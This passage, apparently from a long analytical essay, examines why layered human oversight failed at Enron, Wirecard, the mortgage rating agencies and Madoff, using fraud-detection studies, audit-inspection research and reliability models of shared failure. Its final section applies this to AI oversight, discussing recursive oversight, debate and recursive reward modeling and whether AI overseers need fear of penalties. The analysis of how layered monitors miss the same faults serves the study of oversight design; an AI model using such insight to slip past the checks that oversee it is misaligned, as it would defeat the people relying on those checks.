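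The law professor Roberta Romano is more critical of reforms passed after a crisis, and argued in 2005 that Congress had passed parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in haste, although research suggested they would do little good. If she is right, some of what Coffee regards as erosion is the correction of mistakes. For example, the 2002 law required auditors to check companies' internal controls, which was expensive for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted those companies in 2010. That seems reasonable, but it is much harder to see what mistake the PCAOB would correct by closing an office that represents investors.

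The passage of these laws supports the first half of Coffee's theory. Before Enron and WorldCom collapsed, years of warnings about auditors' consulting fees had produced little more than disclosure rules. Germany kept its two-tier system until Wirecard failed, even though ESMA had criticized it in 2017.

The PCAOB's record fits the second half less well. Its penalties peaked two decades after 2002, after the SEC under a new administration had replaced the board in 2021. If strictness depended mainly on public attention, they should have peaked soon after 2002. The recent cuts also followed a change of administration. A 2010 Supreme Court decision made such changes easier by allowing the SEC to remove board members without showing cause. Fading attention may explain why politicians can now weaken the PCAOB at little political risk, but its strictness also depends heavily on who controls the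 SEC.

Dodd-Frank's rules for rating agencies began to weaken while the financial crisis was still recent. Congress reduced Franken's proposal to a study within two months of the Senate vote, and the SEC suspended much of the new liability a day after the president signed the law. Public anger did not protect the liability rule, because the market needed the agencies and they could refuse to cooperate.

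It is too early to apply the theory to Germany. BaFin completed 10 examinations based on a specific suspicion in 2023 and 5 in 2024, but these numbers are too small to show a trend. The trial of Wirecard's managers has also kept the scandal in the news. A better test will be whether BaFin still uses its search powers against a popular company after ten years without a major fraud.

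## How often does human oversight miss fraud, and how much does it prevent?

Enron, Wirecard and the mortgage ratings became famous because oversight failed, so they can't show how often it fails. Any set of cases chosen for that reason will have a failure rate of 100 percent, however reliable oversight is in general.

Dividing the number of known scandals by the number of audits is no better, because it counts every undiscovered fraud as a success. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies are committing fraud and 33 of the frauds come to light. Only 90 percent of the companies are honest, but an outsider who sees 33 frauds may think about 97 percent are. The detection rate, the share of frauds that oversight finds, is 33 percent.

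Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) point out in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that a sample of public frauds also omits those stopped before outsiders heard of them. A fair assessment of oversight therefore needs an estimate of undetected frauds and separate evidence on prevention.

### The Andersen experiment

Dyck, Morse and Zingales later found a way to estimate hidden fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) uses Arthur Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment, an event that happens to affect two similar groups differently, as a researcher would arrange on purpose in a trial.

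Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After Enron, these companies all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also looked harder. Other companies kept their auditors and attracted less suspicion.

The sample was made up of 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other American companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way, so the sudden scrutiny could expose them but not deter them.

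The calculation needs two assumptions. One is that fraud was equally common in both groups before Andersen collapsed. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients. Suppose that a share F of each group was committing fraud, and that the normal detection rate is d. Then the share of former Andersen clients that get caught is F, and the share of other companies that get caught is F × d. Dividing the second share by the first removes F, which nobody can observe:

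**d = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught**

Dyck and colleagues did this for four kinds of misconduct. They published the total number of cases and the ratio for each kind, and these imply the following counts:

| Kind of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
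| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement cases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The researchers trust the first two rows most, because a new auditor is likely to find accounting problems. A securities lawsuit can also follow from secret price-fixing, for example, which an auditor would probably miss however hard it looked. Combining the first two rows gives a fraud detection rate of 33 percent in normal times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent.

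In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large listed companies were committing a securities fraud that was eventually exposed. If exposed frauds are about a third of the total, then about 10 percent of these companies were committing fraud (3.39 ÷ 0.332), with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 14 percent.

The 3.39 percent figure measures alleged fraud, based on shareholder lawsuits filtered to remove weak ones. Companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing, and some may have been careless rather than dishonest. The same method implies that 41 percent of large companies misreported their accounts in an average year, but Dyck and colleagues caution that many of those errors may have been inconsequential.

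### What could bias the estimate

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of hidden fraud a lower bound, because the extra scrutiny surely missed something. If it exposed only 80 percent of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the normal detection rate would be 27 percent and almost 13 percent of companies would be committing fraud. The Enron and WorldCom scandals also made people more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, so the detection rate at those companies was probably higher than usual in 2002 and 2003. This also makes the method understate hidden fraud.

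Fraud could instead have been more common among Andersen's clients than at other companies, contrary to the assumption that the rates were equal. This is a natural suspicion, since Andersen audited Enron, WorldCom, Waste Management and Sunbeam. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among its clients, the detection rate would be about 50 percent, and just under 7 percent of other companies would be committing fraud.

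The evidence mostly supports the assumption. Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies from 1998 to 2000 on eight measures, including two scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse overall. About 7.0 percent of them faced a securities fraud case over the three years, compared with 8.5 percent of other companies. More of them had to correct their accounts, 16.4 percent against 13.7 percent, but chance could explain the difference. If the difference was real, the detection rate for misreported accounts would be about 40 percent instead of 34. Earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, but leaving Texas out of the sample hardly changes the results.

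From 2004 to 2006, Andersen's former clients had about as many SEC cases and corrected accounts as other companies. They had somewhat more lawsuits, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the scrutiny had only sped up discoveries that would have happened anyway, these companies should have had fewer scandals in those years, because their old frauds had already been exposed.

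A bigger weakness is the small number of cases. The detection rate for frauds exposed by auditors depends on seven frauds at former Andersen clients. Excluding communications and transport companies raises it from 29 to 59 percent. The rate for corrected accounts is much steadier, rising only to 36 percent, but a cautious new auditor may insist on correcting a judgment that another competent auditor would have accepted. The published interval covers chance variation in the counts but not errors like these.

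The 10 percent figure also relies on applying a detection rate for accounting problems to all securities fraud. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47 percent gives about 7 percent. Using the accounting rate is defensible, but anyone who quotes the 10 percent figure should know about it.

Other methods mostly produce similar or higher numbers. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which financial executives thought 18 percent of companies managed their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a statistical model that also estimated that 18 percent of companies manipulated their accounts. Another model put the share of chief executives who manipulate accounts at 73 percent and the detection rate at 6 percent. These studies define misconduct differently, and managing earnings can be legal, so no single figure is as useful as the broadly shared finding that a lot of misconduct goes undetected.

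One third is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the share of frauds detected at large American companies around 2000, though the true rate could easily have been a quarter or a half. This measure is generous to oversight because it counts a fraud as detected if anyone exposes it, even after investors have lost everything. Enron and Wirecard both count as detected.

### Who exposes fraud

In a 2009 study, Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first prompted its exposure. This was often not the person the press credited. For Enron, they named the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower.

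In 64 of the cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The table below shows how the other 152 came to light. Its last column gives more weight to cases with larger settlements and fines.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
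| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Journalists and other media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 11.2% | 7.6% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to protect investors from false accounts, together exposed only 17 percent of these cases. Auditors exposed 16 of the full 216, or 7 percent. If just a third of all frauds come to light, auditors publicly expose 2 or 3 of every 100. They surely also stop some frauds by making clients correct their figures before publication, but nobody can count those.

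It is uncertain who exposed some of the frauds. Only 5 of the 22 cases credited to short sellers had an openly identified short seller. In the other 17, Dyck and colleagues inferred that short sellers had exposed the fraud from a sharp rise in bets against the shares beforehand. Employees may also have secretly tipped off some of the journalists, so the share of cases credited to employees could be too low.

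The people who exposed fraud often came across it while doing something else. An engineer at Northeast Utilities found it while trying to maintain safety standards, and industry regulators can find false statements while using their powers for unrelated purposes. A short seller or an SEC official starts with far less information and has to choose which of thousands of companies to investigate.

Auditors had excellent access but poor incentives to expose fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with only about 15 percent when another outsider exposed it. Among large companies in general, 5 percent changed auditors each year. The auditors who spoke up did not win significantly more new clients. This is direct evidence that auditors can lose business by being strict, as Andersen had reason to fear.

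Employees who exposed a fraud fared even worse. More than a third hid their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Some of the employees who came forward hoped to avoid legal liability for a fraud they had been close to, and others were in a dispute over their own dismissal.

Financial rewards clearly led more employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so these rewards are available for many frauds in that industry. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Three of the rewards were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. Weak lawsuits were less common in health care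 than in other industries, which suggests that the rewards did not lead to more false accusations.

Journalists were the only group with a clear career benefit. Within three years, 6 percent of those who had exposed a fraud had moved to a worse job, compared with 26 percent of similar colleagues, though only 17 journalists had exposed one. A story about a famous company helps a career far more than one about an obscure company. The weighted figures in the table fit this, since the media exposed a much larger share of the biggest frauds. Analysts who exposed a fraud were no more likely to be promoted, but they were less likely to lose a top ranking. Short sellers profit directly when a share price falls.

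After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors' share of the fraud cases exposed by outsiders and employees rose from 6 to 24 percent, and the SEC's rose from 5 to 10 percent. New liability, stronger audit committees and checks on internal controls may all have contributed. But much of the auditors' increase could be temporary, because new auditors were going through the accounts of Andersen's former clients at the time. Those companies made up only about an eighth of the sample in the Andersen experiment but accounted for a third of the frauds that auditors exposed.

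### What inspections do to audits

Preventing fraud is harder to measure than finding it, so researchers have mostly studied whether inspecting audit firms improves their audits. The PCAOB inspects every American firm that audits listed companies, and its inspections began alongside the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's other changes. *Blind Spots*, an early version of a study by Lamoreaux, explains that American data alone therefore cannot isolate the effect of inspections.

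Foreign companies listed in the United States also need an auditor subject to PCAOB inspection, but several governments barred the PCAOB's inspectors from their countries, unintentionally creating a comparison group. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors in these countries with auditors elsewhere that the PCAOB could inspect.

The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less. The two groups of auditors had shown no observable difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries just had different kinds of auditors. The benefit appeared even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

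In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors also had clients that were. They found that the audits of these companies improved after the PCAOB's first inspection, beyond what the threat of inspection alone had achieved. These were not clients whose files the PCAOB might open, so the improvement is hard to explain as auditors tidying up files for the inspectors, as KPMG did with its stolen list.

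Better audits should make investors more willing to believe a company's figures. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices reacted when companies announced profits above or below analysts' forecasts. They compared clients of large American audit firms with foreign companies traded in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. After inspections began, the reaction among the American firms' clients grew by almost 20 percent relative to the others. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 5 percent would now move it by almost 6.

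Other reforms took effect at about the same time, so Gipper and colleagues repeated the test among small American audit firms, which the PCAOB inspected for the first time at different points over three years. The reaction again grew after the inspections. This makes a coincidence much less likely, although the study measures what investors believed and not whether the accounts were true. (Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, but the PCAOB did not fund the study.)

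Inspections may also affect how much companies raise and invest. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* estimates that after an auditor received a report without deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors.

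The best evidence on American firms comes from the inspectors' reports. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines the part of an audit that tests a company's safeguards against false accounts. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in these safeguards must issue an adverse opinion on them. From 2005 to 2009, adverse opinions became less common, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox cite a finding that only 32 percent of companies that later had to correct their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time.

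In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this work. DeFond and Lennox calculated how often the inspectors criticized each audit firm, then looked at the firm's later opinions on its clients. They compared each firm with its own record in other years and allowed for changes that affected all firms in the same year. The predicted chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 5.2 percent after a report with a high rate of criticism (the 90th percentile) and 2.0 percent after one with a low rate (the 10th percentile).

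Adverse opinions also became more common among clients whose accounts really were wrong in the same year, and the large firms charged higher fees, which suggests that they did more work. This is evidence that the firms did not merely become more cautious and criticize sound companies to protect themselves. But the comparison is between harsh and mild inspection reports, so it does not show what would happen without inspections.

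DeFond and Lennox acknowledged in their 2017 paper that earlier research had generally found little evidence that PCAOB inspections improve American audits. The audit profession has called the program largely ineffective. Auditors told interviewers that many of the inspectors' criticisms were disagreements over professional judgment. The PCAOB denies this and says it objects only when an auditor lacks enough evidence.

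Some evidence also suggests that improvements fade. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality* examines audit firms' inspections of their own staff, which the staff can often predict. Teams put extra work into the audits that inspectors later selected. They returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating, but worked harder on that client's later audits after a bad one. A team that knows it has just passed has less reason to be careful, so surprise inspections would probably do more good.

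### Why better audits still miss fraud

Even a careful audit can miss a fraud. Fried and Groswald-Ozery argue in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) that inspections of Chinese auditors, which China began to allow in 2022, may well improve audits but will not protect American investors against fraud that insiders hide from the auditor. That conclusion is too strong, because better audits make some frauds harder to hide. EY, for example, would probably have caught the Wirecard fraud earlier if it had asked the banks directly. But inspectors check whether an auditor gathered enough evidence and do not normally search for fraud the auditor missed.

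The audit profession cites a statistic that looks much more reassuring. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, reports that the PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits by the largest American firms from 2009 to 2022 and found 31 percent of them deficient. Only 37 of the inspected audits, less than 1 percent, led to a major correction of the accounts. The article concludes that inspections confirm auditors' opinions 99 percent of the time.

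Accounts that nobody has corrected can still be wrong, so that conclusion mistakenly counts undiscovered frauds as successes. The 31 percent does not measure wrong accounts either, since an auditor can skip a test and still reach the right answer. The true share of wrong accounts is probably between the two figures, but we cannot tell from either how many frauds the auditors or the inspectors missed.

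The two sets of studies are consistent. Inspecting auditors does some good, since auditors who face inspection report more problems and investors trust the accounts more. But around the time inspections began, roughly two thirds of frauds at large companies went undetected. Even if inspections had since halved that share, a third would still be missed. None of the inspection studies measures how many frauds inspections prevented, so we don't know whether the improvement was anywhere near that large.

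A one-third detection rate is also a weak deterrent. Someone who expects a one in three chance of exposure, and ignores how long it might take, will hold back only if the loss from exposure is more than three times the gain. In the earlier calculation, the penalties Andersen's partners could foresee would have deterred the firm only if the chance of exposure was above 56 percent. The one-third average may understate the chance of exposure for a client like Enron, because a fraud that bankrupts a large company almost always comes out.

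Oversight can miss most frauds and still be worth paying for. Dyck and colleagues estimated that an average fraud costs a company's shareholders about 16 percent of the company's value. In 2004, when American listed companies were worth $16 trillion, reducing the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent would have saved about $25 billion a year. Companies spent about $20 billion a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so that reduction would have justified the expense. Dyck and colleagues did not test whether the act reduced fraud by that much. Their estimate of what hidden fraud costs is also rough because it relies on differences in share returns.

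The detection rate may well be higher today, after two decades of inspections. The Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8 percent in 2025, a drop that Kramer questioned on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, but this cannot settle the matter because the rate does not count undetected frauds. Repeating the Andersen experiment would require another large audit firm to lose all its clients suddenly, which authorities are anxious to avoid. Regulators could instead choose a few hundred companies at random each year and investigate them as thoroughly as KPMG investigated Wirecard, with the power to question banks. This would be expensive, but it would directly count the frauds that ordinary audits miss.

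## Why do extra layers of checking add less protection than expected?

If three checks each miss 20 percent of faults and fail independently, a fault gets past all three only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Enron, Wirecard and the mortgage securities each had at least three layers of oversight, but the layers tended to miss the same problems.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of faults, and half of each check's misses have one common cause, such as a forged document that all three checkers trust. That cause lets 10 percent of faults past every check. The remaining misses are independent and let through about another 0.1 percent. Together the checks miss about 10.1 percent of faults, more than twelve times the 0.8 percent they would miss if all their misses were independent.

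Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and it is perhaps the most widely used way to estimate common-cause failures, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Applied to a chain of checks, it gives roughly

**combined miss rate = β × q + ((1 − β) × q)ⁿ**

Here q is the share of faults that each check misses, n is the number of checks, and β is the fraction of misses that come from the shared cause. Adding checks shrinks only the second term. In the example, two checks miss 11 percent of faults, three miss 10.1 percent, and a hundred would still miss 10 percent. Halving the shared misses would reduce the share of faults missed by three checks to about 5.1 percent.

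A β of one half is only an illustration, and it is high for hardware. One international safety standard gives values between 0.5 and 10 percent, and another checklist gives 30 percent for equipment that scores worst on every question. But even a β of 10 percent raises the combined miss rate from 0.8 to 2.6 percent. Nobody seems to have measured β for auditors and regulators. It could well be higher for them than for hardware, because overseers read one another's conclusions and a fraudster looks for a lie that will fool all of them.

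In the model, a shared cause defeats every check, though in practice it might defeat only two out of three. In the original version, the checks are also identical, and adding one never makes the other checkers less careful.

Shared mistakes also make a low detection rate hard to interpret. If three independent checks together miss two thirds of frauds, each must miss about 87 percent. But checks that each miss only 70 percent could also miss about two thirds together if they nearly always missed the same frauds. Better training might help if each check is weak on its own, but checks that miss the same frauds need to be supplemented with a different kind of check.

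### Every layer relies on the same evidence

Rausand and Lundteigen split a common cause into a root cause, which starts the failure, and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that cause. At Wirecard, the root cause was the lie about the escrow money. The coupling factor was that EY and the accounting panel both relied on information from Wirecard or its trustee. One set of false papers could therefore produce both EY's unqualified opinion and the panel's clean result, even though they looked like separate findings.

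Neither Moody's nor S&P checked whether anyone had verified the loan data, and both underestimated the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. A second AAA rating therefore gave investors much less extra assurance than they might have thought. At Enron, a rule about what to leave out created the same gap in two layers of checking. Deloitte left the Enron audit out of its review because of the lawsuits, and the Public Oversight Board was overseeing that review, so its check didn't cover the audit either.

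Engineers can reduce shared failures by addressing the root cause, or by separating the components and making them less alike. An overseer can't do much to stop a company from lying, but it can get evidence from outside the company. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid varied equipment because it is complicated and leads to maintenance errors. Similarly, an auditor who contacts outsiders has more conflicting answers to sort out.

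BaFin relied on the accounting panel without seeing its file, so it inherited any mistakes the panel had made. This is slightly different from a common-cause failure, which under one widely used definition excludes cascades, where one component's failure causes the next one to fail.

### Each layer assumes another has looked

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure (*Problem of Redundancy Problem*, 2004). One of his reasons was social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the job. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* connects this to research on bystanders. In an unclear situation, people look at those around them, see that nobody seems worried, and conclude that nothing is wrong.

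Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains the numbers in Sagan's example. A lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. If either of two guards can stop an attack, they are 60 percent effective individually and 84 percent effective together. A third guard lowers their combined effectiveness slightly, to 83 percent, a fifth lowers it to 56 percent, and a sixth lowers it to zero.

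Bunn found this too pessimistic, since people with experience of guarding such sites use large forces. If each extra guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, total effectiveness peaks at about 92 percent with five guards. If the multiplier is 0.95, it rises to nearly 100 percent. No public data showed which version was most accurate. Sagan did not claim that extra guards never help.

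More guards can also make each one braver. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. Something similar may be true of auditors. Carl Bass might have been harder to remove from the Enron work if several specialists had objected as firmly as he did.

In all three cases, one layer relied on another. Enron's finance committee treated Andersen's review as the remedy for risky accounting, the German accounting panel waited for KPMG, and investors accepted credit ratings in place of their own research. Each decision was defensible, because a board can't redo an audit and duplicate work is expensive. But those relying on another layer often didn't know what it had tested. Enron's directors could have found out by asking Andersen which transactions worried it most and why.

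Bunn suggested measuring the effect of extra guards with mock attacks, but guards who know about a test are unlikely to shirk during it. Audit firms could run a better test by putting known errors into files without telling the reviewers, then comparing how many errors one reviewer finds with how many two find.

### The checked party influences the checker

A third explanation comes from the economist Jean Tirole. His *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) considers organizations in which an agent does the work, a supervisor reports on it, and a principal relies on the report. An auditor is one of his examples of a supervisor.

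In another example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer tests a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed salary, and the engineer gains nothing by lying. But if they can make secret deals and a bad report would cost the worker $1,000, the worker would offer the engineer anything worth less than that for a clean report. The engineer's salary is the same either way, so the engineer is better off accepting. If the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports become worthless.

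A heavier penalty for bad work can make this worse, because the worker will then offer the engineer more for a clean report. The owner needs either separate evidence of quality or a way to penalize the engineer for false reports.

The favors are seldom bribes, because bribes are too easy to prove. Tirole pointed out that defense contractors hire officials they have dealt with, and can always say they hired them for their talent. Jeffrey Wada, who passed inspection lists to KPMG, hoped for a job there. Enron paid Andersen openly, through consulting fees, and could also punish it by taking its business elsewhere.

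Tirole also explained why a supervisor might side with the agent even if the principal could offer rewards too. The agent usually knows what the supervisor has seen, so it can tell whether the supervisor has kept a bargain. Enron learned that Bass had objected to the Raptors, but its shareholders did not. Long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, and Andersen's team worked year-round on its own floor at Enron.

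Tirole suggested shorter relationships and more use of outsiders, such as independent auditors and officials who move between posts. The American rule that the lead audit partner must give up a client after five years follows the same logic, though some knowledge of the client is lost. Tirole didn't think outsiders were a complete solution, because using special units to check the police, for example, leaves open the question of who will check those units.

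His evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one of his predictions fits audit oversight well. Organizations that cannot trust their supervisors' judgment tend to fall back on impersonal rules, because it is relatively easy to see whether someone followed a rule. Deloitte's peer review of Andersen, for example, tested Andersen's procedures but not its judgments about Enron.

### Madoff and the SEC

Oversight can fail even when the overseen do not pay for it. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, although he did not pay the SEC or choose his examiners.

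Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones while claiming to earn remarkably steady returns by trading shares and options. The scheme lasted until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, then investigated why the agency had missed it. His team searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*).

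The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992. One was submitted in three versions, in 2000, 2001 and 2005, and the last version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations. It had the legal power to examine all of his firm's books and records, even though he had not registered his investment business (Hamilton, 2009).

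The simplest test was to ask an outsider whether Madoff's trades existed. SEC staff came close to doing this several times:

- In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds securities for financial firms, but they got the records from Madoff instead.
- In an examination that began in 2004 or 2005, they drafted a request for trading data to the brokers' self-regulatory body, the NASD. They never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review.
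- In a parallel examination, a financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades reported no activity in his account for the period in question. An assistant director did not follow this up, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply.
- In the investigation that began in 2006, the NASD told them that Madoff had held no options on a certain date. They took it no further.

Madoff expected to be caught in 2006. The ABA Journal reports that he thought the SEC would call the Depository Trust Company on Monday morning and "this will be over".

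The two parallel examinations also added little protection, because both teams made essentially the same mistake. They concentrated on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), and neither seriously considered a Ponzi scheme. The teams came from different SEC offices and didn't know they were examining Madoff at the same time until he told one team that the other already had the information it wanted.

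Kotz found no evidence that financial or personal connections to Madoff had influenced the SEC's work, including an SEC official's relationship with Madoff's niece, whom he later married. He blamed poor planning, inexperienced staff and a willingness to accept implausible answers. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* adds that a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Harry Markopolos, one of the complainants, and declined to take his thick file on Madoff.

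Carelessness explains the unsent letters and ignored replies well enough, though Kotz may have missed subtler influence, since Madoff was a respected figure who had served on SEC advisory committees. An overseer that depends on the overseen for money has a reason to avoid looking for the truth, but removing that reason doesn't ensure that it will make even basic checks.

The failed examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, which reassured some of them. A check that finds nothing can therefore be worse than no check if people rely on it without knowing how little it tested.

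Kotz's office considered the modest remedy of requiring staff to verify a sample of trades or balances with an independent third party whenever an examination involved specific allegations of fraud. A sample could miss a small fraud in a real business, but it would very probably have exposed Madoff, who was not making the trades he reported.

### The four cases compared

The table covers the main overseers in each case before the failure became public. The entries on incentives are judgments, and each row simplifies several layers of oversight.

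| Case | Independent evidence | Independent funding | Power to compel | Incentive to find fault | Who exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Andersen had access, but outside reviewers never opened its Enron files | The SEC only | The SEC only | Weak: a strict auditor could lose the client | Journalists |
| Wirecard | Little: EY and the accounting panel relied on Wirecard and its trustee | The public authorities, but not EY | Limited: neither the panel nor BaFin could question banks | Weak: EY could lose the client, and officials had little to gain | Journalists and whistleblowers; KPMG and EY then pressed for proof |
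| Mortgage ratings | Little: the agencies did not verify loan data | The SEC only | Limited: the SEC could not regulate the rating models | Weak: a strict agency lost deals | No one person: borrowers stopped paying |
| Madoff | Available from outsiders, but the SEC did not pursue it | Yes | Yes | Unclear: no fee to lose, but little to gain | Madoff, by confessing; Markopolos and others had warned the SEC |

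Funding and legal power vary across the four cases in the table, and the SEC had both in the Madoff case. No official layer in any of the four obtained independent evidence and acted on it in time.

That pattern is suggestive, but it can't establish what caused the failures, because the table includes no successes for comparison. Many overseers who never had a scandal may have tested the evidence just as little but had honest clients.

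Comparisons within a case are more useful. After KPMG's report, EY insisted on proof of Wirecard's cash and the fraud collapsed, although the auditor and the client had not changed. In the Madoff case, private firms looked at the same warning signs as the SEC and reached the opposite conclusion.

### What the people who exposed fraud had

Journalists, short sellers and employees usually had evidence from outside the official chain. *Financial Times* reporters looked for Wirecard's partners and customers themselves, and employees saw what was happening inside the company. Staff at one firm that had invested with Madoff used public information to work out that he could not be trading options as he described. The exchanges did not handle enough options, and it was inconceivable that he had found someone to trade with privately.

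Unlike most employees, journalists and short sellers also stood to gain from being right, and they could focus on one company for years.

Someone with a reason to look for faults may have no reason to report them. Many private firms distrusted Madoff and protected themselves by not investing with him. The SEC learned of one firm's analysis only because SEC examiners came across the firm's internal emails in 2004.

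Outsiders are also often wrong, and a short seller can profit from a false accusation. But even a fairly unreliable outsider seems valuable. In the earlier example, a fourth check with the same weakness as the others would lower the combined miss rate from 10.1 to about 10.0 percent. An outsider who misses 60 percent of faults, independently of the other checks, would lower it to about 6.1 percent, assuming someone acts on what the outsider finds.

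Often none of the checkers verified a firm's claims with its bank or clearing house. The *Financial Times* wrote about Wirecard for five years, and detailed complaints about Madoff reached the SEC more than eight years before he confessed. These outsiders had evidence and motivation but could not force a bank or clearing house to answer them. The SEC could have demanded the records that would have settled the matter, but it asked Madoff about the complaints instead.

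## What do these cases change about the standard for overseeing AI?

The usual objection to recursive AI oversight starts from a claim about people. In steps, it runs:

1. Layers of human oversight deserve trust because overseers fear penalties, the loss of a good name, and scandal.
2. AI overseers fear none of these.
3. Layers of AI oversight therefore deserve less trust than layers of human oversight.

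Enron, Wirecard and the mortgage ratings are evidence about the first step. They say nothing about the second.

### Who makes the argument and who resists it

People who defend one step are easier to find than people who defend all three. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody can hold an autonomous weapon responsible for what it does, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. The point applies equally to a machine that checks other machines.

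Gyges (2026) comes closest to the first step in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, an essay about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its work inside the AI developer Anthropic. Gyges contrasts METR with bank regulators, who work for the government and can get bankers sent to prison. These overseers are human, and the penalties would fall on the company they check. But anyone who dismisses a check because it lacks legal force is unlikely to be more impressed by an AI system.

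Researchers on scalable oversight look for ways a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. They hope that a well-designed procedure can substitute for fear, and mostly don't claim that AI overseers feel any. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several such procedures. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors, much as a short seller has a reason to look for false accounts. In recursive reward modeling, developers train models to predict what people prefer, then use those models to give feedback to other models, which can then help train still more capable ones.

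It might also be possible to change the second step. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems some legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, partly so that they would have something to lose by turning on people.

### What the cases refute

The first step is wrong if it means that fear of penalties, lost reputation and scandal is enough to make oversight work, because oversight failed in each case even though all three pressures existed.

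A defender can answer, largely correctly, that the pressures were too weak. Andersen's partners had little reason to expect anything worse than another Waste Management settlement, and Moody's had reason to expect no penalty at all. The cases therefore leave open whether much stronger pressures would be enough. But anyone who gives this answer should also distrust a good deal of existing human oversight, because weak and delayed penalties are common.

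These cases don't show that oversight can work without fear, because every overseer at Enron, Wirecard and the rating agencies was a person or a group of people with something to lose. Hurwicz's tire-slashing device needs no fear, but it makes only one simple judgment, which is much easier than deciding whether a special purpose entity is really independent.

There is also good evidence that these pressures help. Auditors subject to PCAOB inspection reported more problems than auditors who were not, and EY insisted on proof of Wirecard's cash once signing without it was plainly dangerous.

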